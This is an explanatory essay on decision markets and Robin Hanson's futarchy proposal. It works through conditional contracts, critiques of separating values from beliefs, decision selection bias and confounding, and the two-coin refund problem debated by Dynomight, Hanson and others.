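# Decision markets and futarchy as checks on policy choices

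## What a decision market is and what futarchy proposes

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event, so the prices can be read as forecasts. If a contract pays $1 should a certain party win an election, and it trades at 70 cents, traders as a group put the party's chance at about 70 per cent. A decision market is a set of prediction markets, one for each option open to a decision maker. The price in each forecasts how things will go if the decision maker takes that option. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, came up with decision markets in the 1990s and then sketched a form of government based on them, which he called futarchy. Under futarchy, voters choose the goal through their elected representatives, and the prices in decision markets determine the policies.

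### A worked example

Suppose a city council has to decide whether to charge drivers for entering the centre at rush hour. The example uses the mechanism that Hanson (2000) sets out in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*

Before anyone can bet, the council has to choose a welfare measure, a number that defines success and settles the bets. Here the measure, W, runs from 0 to 1 and combines household income, health and travel times. The city's statistics office will publish it five years after the decision.

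The exchange that runs the market then gives depositors two conditional dollars for each real dollar they put in. The "if adopted" dollar becomes a real dollar if the council brings in the charge, and the "if rejected" dollar becomes a real dollar if it does not. Only one of the two can be redeemed, so the exchange can back each pair with one real dollar and carry no risk. The future in which the council takes a given option is called a branch, and each kind of dollar is the currency of one branch.

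What people trade in each branch is a conditional contract: it pays only if the council takes the stated option, and otherwise the exchange cancels the trade and everyone gets their stake back. In the adopted branch the contract pays W dollars if the charge comes in, and buyers pay for it with "if adopted" dollars. The rejected branch has its own contract on W, which buyers pay for with "if rejected" dollars. Say the price settles at 0.62 if adopted and 0.58 if rejected. Traders then expect W to come out 0.04 higher with the charge than without it. (That gap can mislead if the decision itself will reflect news that traders do not yet have, a distortion Hanson calls decision selection bias.)

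A trader, Ana, thinks the market price for W with the charge is too low. She expects W to be 0.70 with the charge and 0.55 without it. She deposits $100 and receives 100 "if adopted" dollars and 100 "if rejected" dollars. She spends 62 of her "if adopted" dollars on 100 contracts and keeps 38. If she makes no other trades and the council rejects the charge, her "if adopted" dollars and contracts become worthless, but her 100 "if rejected" dollars turn into $100, which refunds her deposit.

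She can also bet in the rejected branch, where she wants to sell because she thinks the price is too high. The exchange lets her split her 100 "if rejected" dollars into 100 contracts that pay W and 100 that pay 1 − W. This is again riskless for the exchange, because each pair pays exactly one "if rejected" dollar. She sells the contracts that pay W for 58 "if rejected" dollars and keeps the ones that pay 1 − W. The same $100 backs both bets, since only one branch will count.

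| What happens | What Ana's surviving holdings pay | She ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Charge adopted, W = 0.70 | 38 + (100 × 0.70) | $108 |
| Charge adopted, W = 0.55 | 38 + (100 × 0.55) | $93 |
| Charge rejected, W = 0.55 | 58 + (100 × 0.45) | $103 |
| Charge rejected, W = 0.65 | 58 + (100 × 0.35) | $93 |

Because of the refund, Ana can name a fair price without estimating the chance that the council adopts the charge. Let p be that chance and q the price of a contract in the adopted branch. A buyer gains W − q if the charge is adopted and gets the money back otherwise, so the expected profit is p × (E[W | adopted] − q), where E[W | adopted] is the value of W the buyer expects given adoption. The expected profit is zero, and the price therefore fair, when q equals E[W | adopted], whatever p is.

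But her expected profit is still proportional to p, the chance that the charge is adopted. She expects to make $8 on her 100 adopted-branch contracts if the charge is adopted, so if p is only 5 per cent, the bet is worth 40 cents to her. Hanson lists this among the objections to his scheme and grants that, with trading costs, the reward for backing an unlikely proposal might be too small. He answers that every political system treats unpopular ideas this way, and that their supporters can try them on a small scale first.

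If the market is advisory, councillors look at the prices, 0.62 and 0.58, and then vote as they like. If it is binding, a fixed rule such as "take the option with the highest price" determines the decision.

Ordinary prediction markets sometimes yield the same kind of information by accident. *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives an example from Maine. In one day, a scandal raised the market probability that the Democratic candidate Graham Platner would drop out from 9 to 96 per cent, while the Democrats' chance of winning the seat rose from 54 to 63 per cent. If an 87-point rise in the probability of his exit added 9 points to the party's chance of winning, a certain exit would add about 10.3 points (9 ÷ 0.87), which is roughly how much Platner's candidacy was reducing that chance. This inference works only if the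 scandal affected the party's chances solely through the prospect of his exit. A pair of conditional contracts, one for "stays" and one for "drops out", would have shown the number directly and before the scandal, when the party could have made more use of it.

Markets close to this have existed for decades. From 1996 the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa, offered contracts on each US party's share of the vote given various possible opponents. According to Hanson, Bob Dole looked like a weak Republican candidate against Bill Clinton in the 1996 prices, because at every point some other Republican had a higher expected share. The Republicans nominated Dole anyway. Decision markets can also compare more than two options. Open Philanthropy (2014), a grant-making organisation, recorded Hanson's example of an aid agency that opens a market on how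 much each proposed project would reduce mortality, and funds the projects with the largest predicted effect.

### From an idea about advice to a form of government

Hanson dates the idea to 25 April 1996. In *My Best Idea* (2026), an anniversary post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he describes it as a combination of two older ideas. Economists had long known that speculative markets, where people buy in the hope of selling later at a profit, are good at combining scattered information, and decision theorists had long known that information is valuable mainly because it improves decisions. Hanson had spent some years promoting markets on the usual topics of news and punditry before he asked, as a graduate student at Caltech, which markets would be most valuable to someone making a decision. *Issues In Information Market Design* makes the practical argument that the cost of running markets depends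 on how many questions one asks and hardly at all on which ones, so one may as well ask about important outcomes given big decisions. One example is whether an interruption of Saudi oil supplies is more likely if American troops leave the country.

Hanson first published the idea as a source of advice. As he recalls in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, his 1999 article "Decision Markets", in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, explained how such conditional estimates could inform decisions. In a 1999 talk, also called *Decision Markets*, he described policy advice as an industry supplied by journalists, academics and advocates, and proposed markets on questions like the expected level of crime given gun control.

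A year later, Hanson went much further, proposing in his manifesto *Futarchy* (2000) that a nation should "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". The first version of the long paper behind the manifesto dates from September 2000. A 2007 revision answers thirty-three objections, and the journal version, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013), addresses thirty.

In the paper, Hanson presents himself as an engineer who is happy to work on a concept with a 5 per cent chance of success if success would pay thirty times the cost of trying. He wants readers to find futarchy promising enough to build the next prototype. He expects it to start small, and his scenarios move from a company to a central bank to a country.

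The board of the company, OldTek, may be too slow to fire its chief executive. Hanson thinks boards usually are, because directors have weak incentives and often owe their seats to the chief executive. OldTek amends its charter so that two special markets in its shares are always open. Trades in the "dump" market stand only if the chief executive leaves by the end of the quarter, and trades in the "keep" market stand only if the chief executive stays. The welfare measure is the share price. If the dump price is clearly higher, the board must fire the chief executive within the next quarter. Hanson suggests that the price should count as clearly higher if the best offer to buy in the dump market exceeds the best offer to sell in the keep market for 90 per cent of the quarter's last week. A disgruntled junior employee can trade anonymously on what he knows. The chief executive can trade too,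 but only under his own name, so that other traders can allow for his motive.

To apply futarchy to monetary policy, the government would first define how to measure the policy's success. Hanson's example is growth minus unemployment minus inflation, summed over the next forty quarters, with a penalty for swings from one quarter to the next. Each week, speculators would trade contracts on that sum in three markets, one for raising interest rates, one for lowering them and one for leaving them the same. If the "raise" or "lower" price stayed above the "same" price through the week, rates would move accordingly. Information about the economy that officials now receive in private would become public, and monetary experts who wanted to influence rates would have to persuade speculators. Hanson chooses monetary policy as an example because specialists mostly agree about which statistics matter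 but disagree about how to influence them.

At the national level, elected representatives would define and oversee a measure that Hanson calls GDP+, an improved version of gross domestic product. One market would estimate GDP+ under existing policy, and a separate market would estimate it under each proposal. The contracts would pay in something people are content to hold for decades, such as shares in a broad index fund. If GDP+ were 0.127, each contract would be worth 0.127 of a share.

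A bill becomes law at once if a market clearly shows higher expected welfare with it than without it, under the current definition of welfare. A second market can veto the bill by clearly showing lower expected welfare under the definition that will be in force after some delay, such as a year. The veto guards against mistakes in the definition. Someone who notices that a bill would score well only because the current definition overlooks something can bet that the legislature will have fixed the definition by then.

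In Hanson's sample settings, anyone may propose a policy for a fee of $100,000 and receives ten times that amount if the proposal succeeds. The price gap must be at least twice the spread between buying and selling prices, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. Courts can strike down proposals that violate a bill of rights or would substantially change how the country measures welfare. Under these cautious rules, speculators could approve looser regimes with lower fees or narrower measures. A single stadium would have no detectable effect on national GDP+, but a general policy on stadiums might, and that policy could let markets in regional welfare decide each case.

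None of this has happened at the scale of a government. Betting on events has boomed, and Truthdig's *What Are the Chances* puts the combined monthly volume of the exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi at nearly $24 billion by April 2026. But Marginal Revolution describes the world as "still decades behind" Hanson on decision markets, although some organisations have begun trying them in the last few years.

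### Why Hanson trusts speculators over legislatures

Hanson's argument for futarchy assumes that democracies fail largely because they do not gather enough of the available information, that speculative markets are the best general institution for gathering it, and that people can tell afterward whether a nation has become rich and happy or poor and miserable.

He attributes the failure of democracies first to voters. One vote almost never decides anything, so a voter has little reason to study policy, and surveys from the 1990s found that 29 per cent of American adults could name their member of Congress. He concedes that uninformed voters need not produce bad policy, because random errors cancel in a large electorate and voters can take cues from better-informed parties and newspapers. Some political scientists he cites conclude that collective opinion on domestic matters is close to what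 it would be if voters were fully informed. He counters with cases where the public knows what experts think and disagrees. He argues that policy on tariffs and immigration tends to follow the public, and that governments that consult academics often want to justify a decision they have already made. He also infers from the huge differences in growth between countries that bad policy must do great economic harm, but this inference is loose because countries differ in many ways besides how well informed their policies are.

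Speculators face different incentives. Anyone who sees that a price is wrong can earn money by correcting it. As Hanson puts it in the manifesto, those who know they lack relevant knowledge stay away, and those who wrongly think they have it lose money until they stop. The average trader does not need to be wise. Studies of election markets found that traders as a group favoured their own candidates, as voters do, but those who posted the offers that others accepted were much less biased. These traders invested twice as much as the rest, made a sixth as many errors, and had a disproportionate influence on the price.

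Hanson cites direct comparisons between markets and other forecasts. Racetrack odds improved on the forecasts of racing experts, and orange juice futures improved on the government's weather forecasts for Florida. In 451 of 596 comparisons, election markets came closer than major national polls to the results of US presidential elections. At the computer maker Hewlett-Packard, an internal market beat the official forecast of printer sales 6 times out of 8.

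This is good evidence that markets forecast well, but weaker evidence for futarchy. The questions were short-term ones with clear answers, and most had nothing to do with choosing between policies. The markets usually beat polls or official forecasts, and Hanson himself notes that no study compares them with academic-style institutions, their obvious rival as a source of policy advice. He also names two main possible exceptions to market efficiency: a tendency to overprice long shots in betting markets with high trading costs, and long-term movements in aggregate prices, such as stock market bubbles. The price of a contract on national welfare over several decades would be of the second kind. Futarchy has some protection from such movements because it uses only the difference between two prices, which would not change if optimism raised both equally. Later trials inside organisations are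 also inconclusive. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* notes that Google, Microsoft, the CIA and others have run internal prediction markets, with mixed success and always on a small scale.

Hanson also argues that economists who would act on a statistical study should be willing to act on a market price. Many economists will recommend a policy because a study suggests that it raises GDP. If the study is convincing, it should also convince speculators, and if they still disagree, they probably have a reason. The argument is a good one, but a minister can ask to see a study's regression and dispute it, while a price comes without reasons. Hanson himself says that the best bettors on horse races cannot explain what they know.

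### Can values and beliefs be separated?

Futarchy depends on separating two tasks of government, aggregating values and aggregating information. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson described democracy as combining a system for each, and said he wanted to replace only the second. Tyler Cowen, his colleague at George Mason, doubts that the two can be separated so neatly. In Marginal Revolution's *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (2007), Cowen predicted that futarchy could succeed only "on a very partial basis". He thinks elections matter less for finding the best policy than for what they let people express, and for the morale and cohesion that follow. A system that produced better policies could still be a worse government if citizens no longer felt it was theirs.

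Hanson conceded a good deal in his reply on Overcoming Bias. He agreed that the non-policy functions of government are important and said he had never called the separation easy. He also agreed that ideas this big are unlikely to be adopted wholesale and would work out very differently than anyone expects, so he concluded that people should try them on small scales first. When Cowen later told a newspaper that he would not want prediction markets to run an entire government, Hanson answered in *Cowen Disses Futarchy* that one could say the same of voting, judges or a free press, since every institution is simpler than the problems it handles. That is true, but no existing government relies on any one of those institutions alone. Hanson's own design keeps a legislature, courts and a bill of rights around the markets, so the two men may disagree mostly about how much of the government the markets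 should run.

In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson still maintained that politics could "largely (if not entirely)" separate facts from values. He argued that it doesn't because people enjoy feeling righteous alongside their allies. When two sides differ only in values, they look symmetrical to an onlooker, but a factual claim (the other side denies the climate is warming, say) lets people justify crushing their opponents for everyone's good. If he is right, this explains why organisations resist prediction markets. It also creates a problem for futarchy, because people who like to present fights about values as disputes about facts will keep doing so when the legislature debates the formula for GDP+.

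Values and beliefs are hardest to separate in the formula for national welfare. Hanson suggests starting with something like the square root of GDP in each period, averaged over the future with a discount of a few per cent a year. The root makes extra income count for less as a country grows richer. One refinement is to take the root separately for each group of citizens and add up the results, which rewards equality. Two groups with incomes of 100 each score 10 + 10 = 20, while two groups with 196 and 4, the same total, score 14 + 2 = 16. Representatives could then add terms for lifespan, leisure, the environment or happiness. The weight given to leisure is a question of values, but a voter's answer will depend on what they believe leisure does for people, and no market prices that belief.

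Legislators could also abuse the welfare formula by adding a term that is large if a road they want exists and zero otherwise. Speculators would then predict that the road raises measured welfare. Hanson would let courts reject such terms and otherwise rely on public scandal. At worst, he says, the country would return to something like ordinary democracy.

A more general worry is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The critic Sunil Suri raised this objection and also argued that a society should not pursue one value. Hanson replied in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, on Overcoming Bias, that consistent choice requires a single scale for ranking outcomes, and that every political system has a measure that determines who wins. In a democracy that measure is votes, which politicians game. The comparison is fair up to a point, but voters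 can punish a government for a harm nobody had thought to list, whereas a formula covers only the harms written into it. The veto market narrows this difference for flaws that come to light within the delay.

Hanson accepts that the markets would magnify errors of measurement. A policy that raised measured welfare without raising real welfare would pass as easily as one that raised both. His remedy is to measure more things, even badly. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect whatever the tests miss, but adding noisy measures of the rest would make the teacher's income unpredictable. Speculators mind such risk much less, he argues, so the welfare formula can include even rough indicators, such as the median ranking of a city's beauty by several independent commissions. This remedy does less to stop people from designing proposals around whatever the commissions happen to reward.

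The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz would drop the formula. Under his alternative, predictocracy, markets forecast how later decision makers will intuitively judge a proposal, according to Overcoming Bias' *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy*. That could handle small decisions as well as large ones, and it spares the legislature from having to define a formula, which it may do badly. Hanson replied that case-by-case judgments also contain errors. He compared the problem to fitting a curve to data, where noisier points call for a simpler curve, so a simple formula may track people's values better than their verdicts on individual cases. The dispute depends on how noisy those verdicts are, and neither of them had evidence on that.

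The long wait for outcomes is a difficulty for any version. Paul Hewitt, whose critique is the subject of Hanson's *Hewitt on Futarchy*, objected that traders would have to forecast twenty or more years of statistics when a decision is made. Hanson's standard answer, which he also gave to Suri, is that anyone who judges policies by their long-run consequences must estimate them somehow, and nobody has shown that markets would do it worse. To shorten the wait, he also proposes defining total welfare as a combination of this year's figure and total welfare as the legislature will define it next year. Traders would then be betting partly on future legislators' opinions, which brings futarchy closer to Abramowicz's scheme than the slogan suggests.

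### What the market checks

One can think of a decision market as a checker, a procedure that tests whether an answer is good without trusting whoever produced it. The council in the example does not have to trust the traders or the campaigners for the congestion charge. If the charge comes in, traders who forecast W badly will lose money to those who forecast it well, whatever they said in public.

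That test comes five years after the decision, so when the council votes it has only prices, which are traders' guesses about the future score. The test also counts only what W measures. If drivers avoid the charge by cutting through side streets, and W's formula has no term for noise, a trader earns nothing for foreseeing the noise.

The outcome can test only the price for the option the council chose. Suppose the council adopts the charge and the office later publishes a W of 0.60. Everyone who bought at 0.62 and held on loses two cents a contract. The charge was still the right choice if W would have been 0.55 without it, but the wrong one if W would have been 0.64. The trades at 0.58, which were conditional on no charge, were cancelled years earlier because no statistic could have settled them. Over many decisions, an observer can check whether prices for the adopted options match outcomes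 on average. But the gap of 0.04 between the two prices, which decided the matter, remains a forecast unless someone finds another way to learn what would have happened without the charge.

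## Why a price given a policy can differ from the policy's effect

The gap between the two prices in the congestion-charge market, 0.62 and 0.58, may not equal the charge's effect on the city. A contract in the adopted branch pays W if the council adopts the charge for any reason, and the council's reason may itself reveal something about the city.

Health statistics have the same problem. In a given year, people with high levels of vitamin D in their blood are about 56 per cent as likely to die as people with low levels. But they also tend to be thinner and richer and to smoke less, and randomised trials, in which chance decides who takes the supplement, suggest that it reduces the risk of death a little at most. A customer's vitamin D level is therefore useful to a life insurer estimating that customer's risk of death, but the trials are a better guide to whether the customer would benefit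 from taking the pills.

The fair price of the adopted contract is still E[W | adopted]. But the council wants to know the average of W if someone made it adopt the charge and changed nothing else, which statisticians write as E[W | do(adopt)]. Decision selection bias is the difference between the two.

The bias can make a beneficial policy look harmful. Suppose the charge would raise W by 0.04 whatever else happens. The city's economy is equally likely to turn out strong, with a W of 0.70 if there is no charge, or weak, with a W of 0.50. Before they vote, councillors will see a confidential revenue forecast that tells them which is coming. In a weak economy they need the money and adopt the charge with probability 0.8; in a strong one they adopt it with probability 0.2. Traders know all of this except the contents of the forecast. For them, adoption means an 80 per cent chance of a weak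 economy, so the adopted contract is worth (0.8 × 0.54) + (0.2 × 0.74) = 0.58. Rejection means an 80 per cent chance of a strong economy, so the rejected contract is worth (0.8 × 0.70) + (0.2 × 0.50) = 0.66. The charge therefore appears to lower W by 0.08, although it would raise it by 0.04. Traders have still priced both contracts correctly. If the council were certain to adopt the charge, W would average 0.64, but a trader who paid 0.64 for the adopted contract would lose 6 cents on average whenever the charge was adopted.

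Hanson has known about this problem for as long as he has promoted decision markets, and he dates his first public discussion of it to a talk in October 1999. In *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002, he attributed the problem to information that the decision makers will use and the traders lack. He drew an oval in which each point stands for a pair of share prices, one if the board fires the chief executive and one if it does not. Traders know only that the true pair lies somewhere in the oval, while the board will know the exact point.

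Conditional prices can favour the worse choice even when there are only two possibilities. Say the shares will be worth $100 if the board dumps the chief executive. If it doesn't, there is an 80 per cent chance that they will be worth $90 and a 20 per cent chance that they will be worth $130, or $98 on average. On the traders' information, the board should therefore dump. But a board that knows which value is correct will keep the chief executive only if it is $130, so the "keep" contract trades at $130 and the "dump" contract at $100. That board doesn't need the market, but the prices mislead anyone else who takes them as advice.

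Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, calls his example a worst case and uses drawings of many other ovals to suggest that the problem is rare. This is weak evidence, because the share of ovals that cause the problem doesn't indicate the share of real decisions that do.

### Confounding without secrets

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical case in which every trader has the same information. American voters in 2016 want to know whether electing Hillary Clinton rather than Jeb Bush would change the risk of a North Korean nuclear attack. Everyone knows that the world is in one of seven equally likely states and that the choice of president does not affect the risk in any of them.

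| State | Kim Jong-un overthrown? | Who wins the election | Attack, whoever wins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Clinton | Yes |
| 2 | No | Clinton | No |
| 3 | No | Bush | Yes |
| 4 | No | Bush | No |
| 5 | Yes | Clinton | No |
| 6 and 7 | Yes | Bush | No |

If someone stepped in and made Clinton president, the chance of an attack would be 2/7, because it happens in states 1 and 3. It would also be 2/7 for Bush. But Clinton wins in three states and Bush wins in four, with an attack in one state of each group, so the chance of an attack is 1/3 given that Clinton wins and 1/4 given that Bush does. Voters who followed the market would choose Bush, even though every trader knows that making him president wouldn't lower the chance of an attack. Kim's survival is a confounder, a common cause of the choice and the outcome.

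This bias does not come from refunds. The contracts in the example pay on joint events, such as "Clinton wins and there is an attack", and nobody gets a stake back. That contract trades at 1/7, and dividing by Clinton's 3/7 chance of winning gives 1/3 again. Bailey (2025), in *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets*, recommends joint contracts because they let people cash in at least some of their holdings before the decision is made. An exchange that may have to undo trades cannot let people withdraw their profits until then. But the number a decision maker calculates from the prices of joint contracts is still a conditional probability, with the same bias.

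A reader objected that if Kim's fate were known before the election, traders could take it into account. Anders_H replied that people trade first, then the confounding event happens, then the decision is made, and the outcome comes last. Anyone who trades before the confounding event has to bet on what the decision will reveal about it.

Anders_H considered two repairs. The first is to run separate markets for each state of the confounder and average them, weighting each state by its probability. Here the chance of an attack given Clinton is 1/2 if Kim survives and 0 if he falls, and weighting these by 4/7 and 3/7 gives the correct 2/7. But each extra yes-or-no confounder doubles the number of markets, and people would argue about which confounders to include. The second repair is to commit absolutely to letting the market choose the president, so that only prices can affect the decision.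 Anders_H thought this would definitely work in theory, and a reader pointed out that it was Hanson's original proposal.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld argued that futarchy implements evidential decision theory. That theory recommends the act that would be the best news to learn one had taken, whereas causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects.

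The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Hanson's 2002 slides already mention. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Evidential theory recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is inside. Causal theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what the closed box already contains. Philosophers have not settled which theory is right. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with David Lewis's charge that evidential theory recommends an irrational policy of managing the news. But they think Newcomb's problem doesn't prove the charge, because some rival theories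 also recommend taking one box.

*Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) showed that an agent who repeats whatever has gone well before ends up following evidential decision theory. The agent learns the average result on the occasions when it took each action, and that average also reflects whatever else was true on those occasions. Traders in a decision market learn from a similar record, because they win or lose money only on the option that is chosen.

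The labels "evidential" and "causal" still fit the problem awkwardly. A reader of *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw*, a reply to the critics on LessWrong, observed that the two theories agree about everyday choices and disagree only in strange cases like Newcomb's, while conditional prices go wrong in everyday cases. In the city council example, a councillor who follows evidential theory has read the revenue forecast, so the councillor learns nothing more about the economy from the vote and judges the charge better by 0.04. The traders haven't read the forecast, and even a trader who firmly believes in causal theory will bid 0.58 for the adopted contract because of how the contract pays.

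Hanson answered that if traders had the same information and decision theory as the decision maker, they would all agree on the conditional estimates. This is correct, but the disagreement is about markets where their information differs, and Hanson accepts that prices can mislead there. In practice, then, one can ask what traders and the decision maker each learn, and when, without resolving Newcomb's problem.

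The reader did apply Newcomb's problem to a market, assuming that the decision maker occasionally chooses at random. This is a way to recover causal prices, though it has its own drawbacks. If the predictor could not foresee the random choices, the only stable prices implied a zero chance of finding the million under either option, so the decision maker would take both boxes. If the predictor could foresee them, the decision maker would take only one box.

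### Two coins

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), compared conditional markets to observational studies. In a play-money market at the time, the estimated chance of a nuclear launch in 2022 was 18 per cent if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and an implied 5.4 per cent if it did not. Traders may have thought a no-fly zone would lead to dogfights and escalation. But a declaration would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people knew, and aggressive leaders might also send tanks. Dynomight thought the first explanation was probably right, though the two prices alone could not show which was.

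Fixing the decision date well before the outcome prevents the outcome from causing the decision, but it doesn't remove this kind of confounder. In another of Dynomight's examples, a billionaire rumoured to have a grudge against a company's bad chief executive buys the company. If the chief executive is fired next month, the rumours are probably true and the billionaire may be about to wreck the company out of spite. So the price given a firing is low, even though firing the chief executive is a good idea.

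Dynomight also found a problem with binding markets, which Anders_H had thought safe. Suppose a decision goes ahead only if the price ends above 25 per cent. The price is now 30, and a trader who thinks it should be 20 is considering a bet against it. If the trader is right, others will probably work this out too, the price will fall below 25, and the exchange will cancel the bet, so the trader will gain nothing. If the trader is wrong, the bet will stand and lose. Traders who think the price is too high therefore stay out, and the price drifts up.

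In 2025 Dynomight turned this into a problem about two coins, each with its own market. A contract pays $1 if its coin lands heads. When trading closes, someone flips the coin with the higher price, and everyone who traded on the other coin gets a refund. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59 per cent chance that it always lands heads. Coin A is the better choice by one percentage point. But traders may find out which way coin B always lands before trading closes.

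Consider a trader who buys a B contract at price x before anyone knows. With probability 0.59 the coin is always-heads. Assume that its price then rises to the top, so that the bet stands and the trader gains 1 − x. With probability 0.41 it is always-tails. Let c be the chance that the exchange then cancels B's market, because people have found out and sold. The trader gets a refund in that case and otherwise loses x. The expected profit is

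0.59(1 − x) − 0.41(1 − c)x,

which is zero when

x = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41c).

If c, the trader's confidence that the others will find out about coin B in time, is 0, the break-even price for B is $0.59, which matches its average value. If c is 0.5, the price is about $0.74. If c is 1, it is $1, because the contract then stands only when it wins, so the trader can't lose by buying it. Once c exceeds about 4 per cent, the trader has a reason to pay more for B than for A, which is priced at $0.60, even though B is worse on average.

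Bolton Bailey, who later wrote the proposal for joint contracts, set up this market in 2025 on Manifold, an exchange that uses play money. Under the rules, the nature of coin B would be revealed twenty-four hours before the close. Before the reveal, B traded at around $0.90. By the formula, this implies traders put c at about 84 per cent. Hanson modelled the same market with a single error rate for both kinds of coin, so an always-heads coin could also lose by accident. On that assumption, a price of $0.90 corresponds to an error rate of about 14 per cent. Another user tried to correct the price by opening derivative markets on the two coins, but failed.

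The experiment confirmed that people respond to the refund as Dynomight predicted, and that a price can be 31 cents too high even when nobody is confused about the odds. But it was a single market designed to produce the effect, so it cannot show how often the effect arises elsewhere. It also did not lead to a bad decision, because the prices that counted were the closing prices, and those were accurate after the reveal.

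*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, in the exchange's newsletter, compares the set-up to gerrymandering, a real fault in republics that nobody calls fatal. It lists three artificial features: traders know the odds exactly, the rules guarantee a reveal before the close, and the market's own prices decide the matter. Exact odds are not essential, because the formula works just as well with a rough guess in place of 0.59. Prices decide the matter in any binding market. The guaranteed reveal is the unusual feature, though milder versions are common, since statistics come out and officials leak information while people are still trading.

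The newsletter also reports a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors in which conditional markets chose Manifold's moves against a user called Tumbles. Tumbles fixed each move before the market opened and could bet during part of each round. Manifold won 4–3. This result provides almost no evidence for futarchy, since someone choosing at random would win such a match half the time.

### Price, then information, then decision

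Dynomight replied to the point about accurate closing prices with a second version, in which nobody knows when the market will close. Each day someone draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the market closes. If it is 2, everyone learns the nature of coin B. Otherwise nothing happens. The reveal and the close are equally likely to come first, so c is 0.5 and B trades at about 74 cents. Half the time the market closes at that price and picks the wrong coin.

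With these coins the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the loss can be much larger. If B had only a 45 per cent chance of being always-heads, its break-even price would be 0.45 / (1 − 0.55 × 0.5), or about 62 cents. It would still be chosen over a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time.

Hanson accepted that prices in both versions are badly biased and that acting on them naively would be a mistake, but he denied that this condemns futarchy. The bias arises only when traders set a price, information then comes out, and someone uses that information to decide, so he advised avoiding this sequence. Organisers can announce the moment of decision shortly beforehand, so that traders need not worry about what the decision maker might learn later. They can also let people with inside information trade, so that the price reflects what they know. He also suggested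 measuring prices over a short, known period and paying more for information just before it, to draw out news that might otherwise arrive during the measurement.

Hanson proposes that decision makers who do not know when they will want to decide open a new set of markets at each possible moment, with "wait" as an extra option. This works well for the coins. If no news can arrive between the price and the flip, B is worth 0.59 and A is worth 0.60. If waiting does not reduce the payoff and the reveal is certain to come, waiting is worth (0.59 × 1) + (0.41 × 0.60), or about 0.84, because one can flip B if it turns out to be good and A otherwise. The price of "wait" now includes the value of the coming information, which had been inflating the price of B.

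The remedies are harder to apply outside a coin game. A city would need a new round of trading whenever the council might act, and councillors with inside information would have to want to trade on it. Some decisions also have more than one cause. Readers of Hanson's blog raised the case of a corporate raider who takes over a company, fires the chief executive and ruins the firm. Hanson answered that the market should be conditional on the board approving the dismissal, since that is what the board controls. One reader replied that the board might no longer control anything after a takeover. Hanson's version is still the better contract because it excludes dismissals the board did not choose, but it cannot account for a change in who sits on the board.

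### The trader who tips the decision

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, accepted half of Dynomight's argument. Suppose a trader thinks a coin is 40 per cent likely to land heads, and someone will toss it only if the contract ends above 50 cents. Soares agreed that it can make sense for the trader to pay 45 cents, because either the price stays low and the trader gets a refund, or someone has discovered that the coin is more likely to land heads than the trader thought.

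Suppose a trader accidentally pushes the price from 40 to 51 cents five minutes before the close. The trader knows who moved the price, so they should sell rather than infer that somebody has discovered something. Soares concluded that nobody should push an option into first place unless they believe in it on its merits.

If Soares is right, the prices of trailing options are poor forecasts, but the winner is still the best option. His example is a market on cancer treatments, one of which is amputating the left leg. Amputation is a terrible idea unless pending tests give an unusual result, which has a 1 per cent chance. Its contract is nearly free to hold and pays well in that one case, so people will bid it up. They will stop before it takes the lead, because if it led, the surgeon might amputate.

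Soares's rule holds when no more information can arrive between the trade and the decision, so it fails in the version with the random close. Suppose B is 45 per cent likely to be always-heads, and a trader raises its price from 0.59 to 0.61, which puts it ahead of A. If B is a dud, there is an even chance that the reveal will come before the close and the exchange will refund the bet. The trader therefore expects a profit of nearly a cent per contract, even though they know that A is better. Soares and Hanson thus rely on the same condition.

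Dynomight granted that the last person to trade has a reason to be honest if they know they are the last, but worried that everyone would then wait for the final seconds, which is a poor way to combine what people know. Other readers countered that if all the traders have the same information and all bid up coin B in the hope that someone else will investigate it, nobody investigates, B wins and they lose money. Dynomight answered that traders in real markets have different beliefs, and that most people would revise their opinion of an option if they learned its closing price in advance. That seems right, so early prices will usually contain some bias. How much of it remains at the close depends on whether traders have time to react to one another.

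Dynomight also proved that no payment formula can remove the problem from a market that always refunds bets on options not taken. In the proof, a trader pays x for a contract, the final price is y, the outcome is z, and the payout can be any function f(x, y, z) that returns x to the trader whenever y is below a threshold. The proof compares two sets of beliefs that agree on how likely the price is to reach the threshold and on everything that would happen if it did, but disagree about what the option would do when the price falls short.

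For example, two traders both think that a policy has a 50 per cent chance of going ahead and that W would average 0.7 in the cases where it does. In the cases where it doesn't, the first trader thinks W would have averaged 0.1 under the policy, and the second thinks 0.5. Across all cases, the first therefore expects the policy to produce an average W of 0.4, and the second expects 0.6. Every possible contract is still worth the same to both of them, because they disagree only about cases in which they get their money back. No payout formula can therefore make both of them bid the W they expect from the policy.

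The proof as first published had a gap because it required the two sets of beliefs to agree only on the average outcome when the policy goes ahead. A reader, Baram Sosis, pointed out that a payout can depend nonlinearly on the outcome, so two distributions with the same average outcome can have different expected payouts. Dynomight then repaired the proof by requiring the beliefs to agree on the whole joint distribution of price and outcome when the policy goes ahead.

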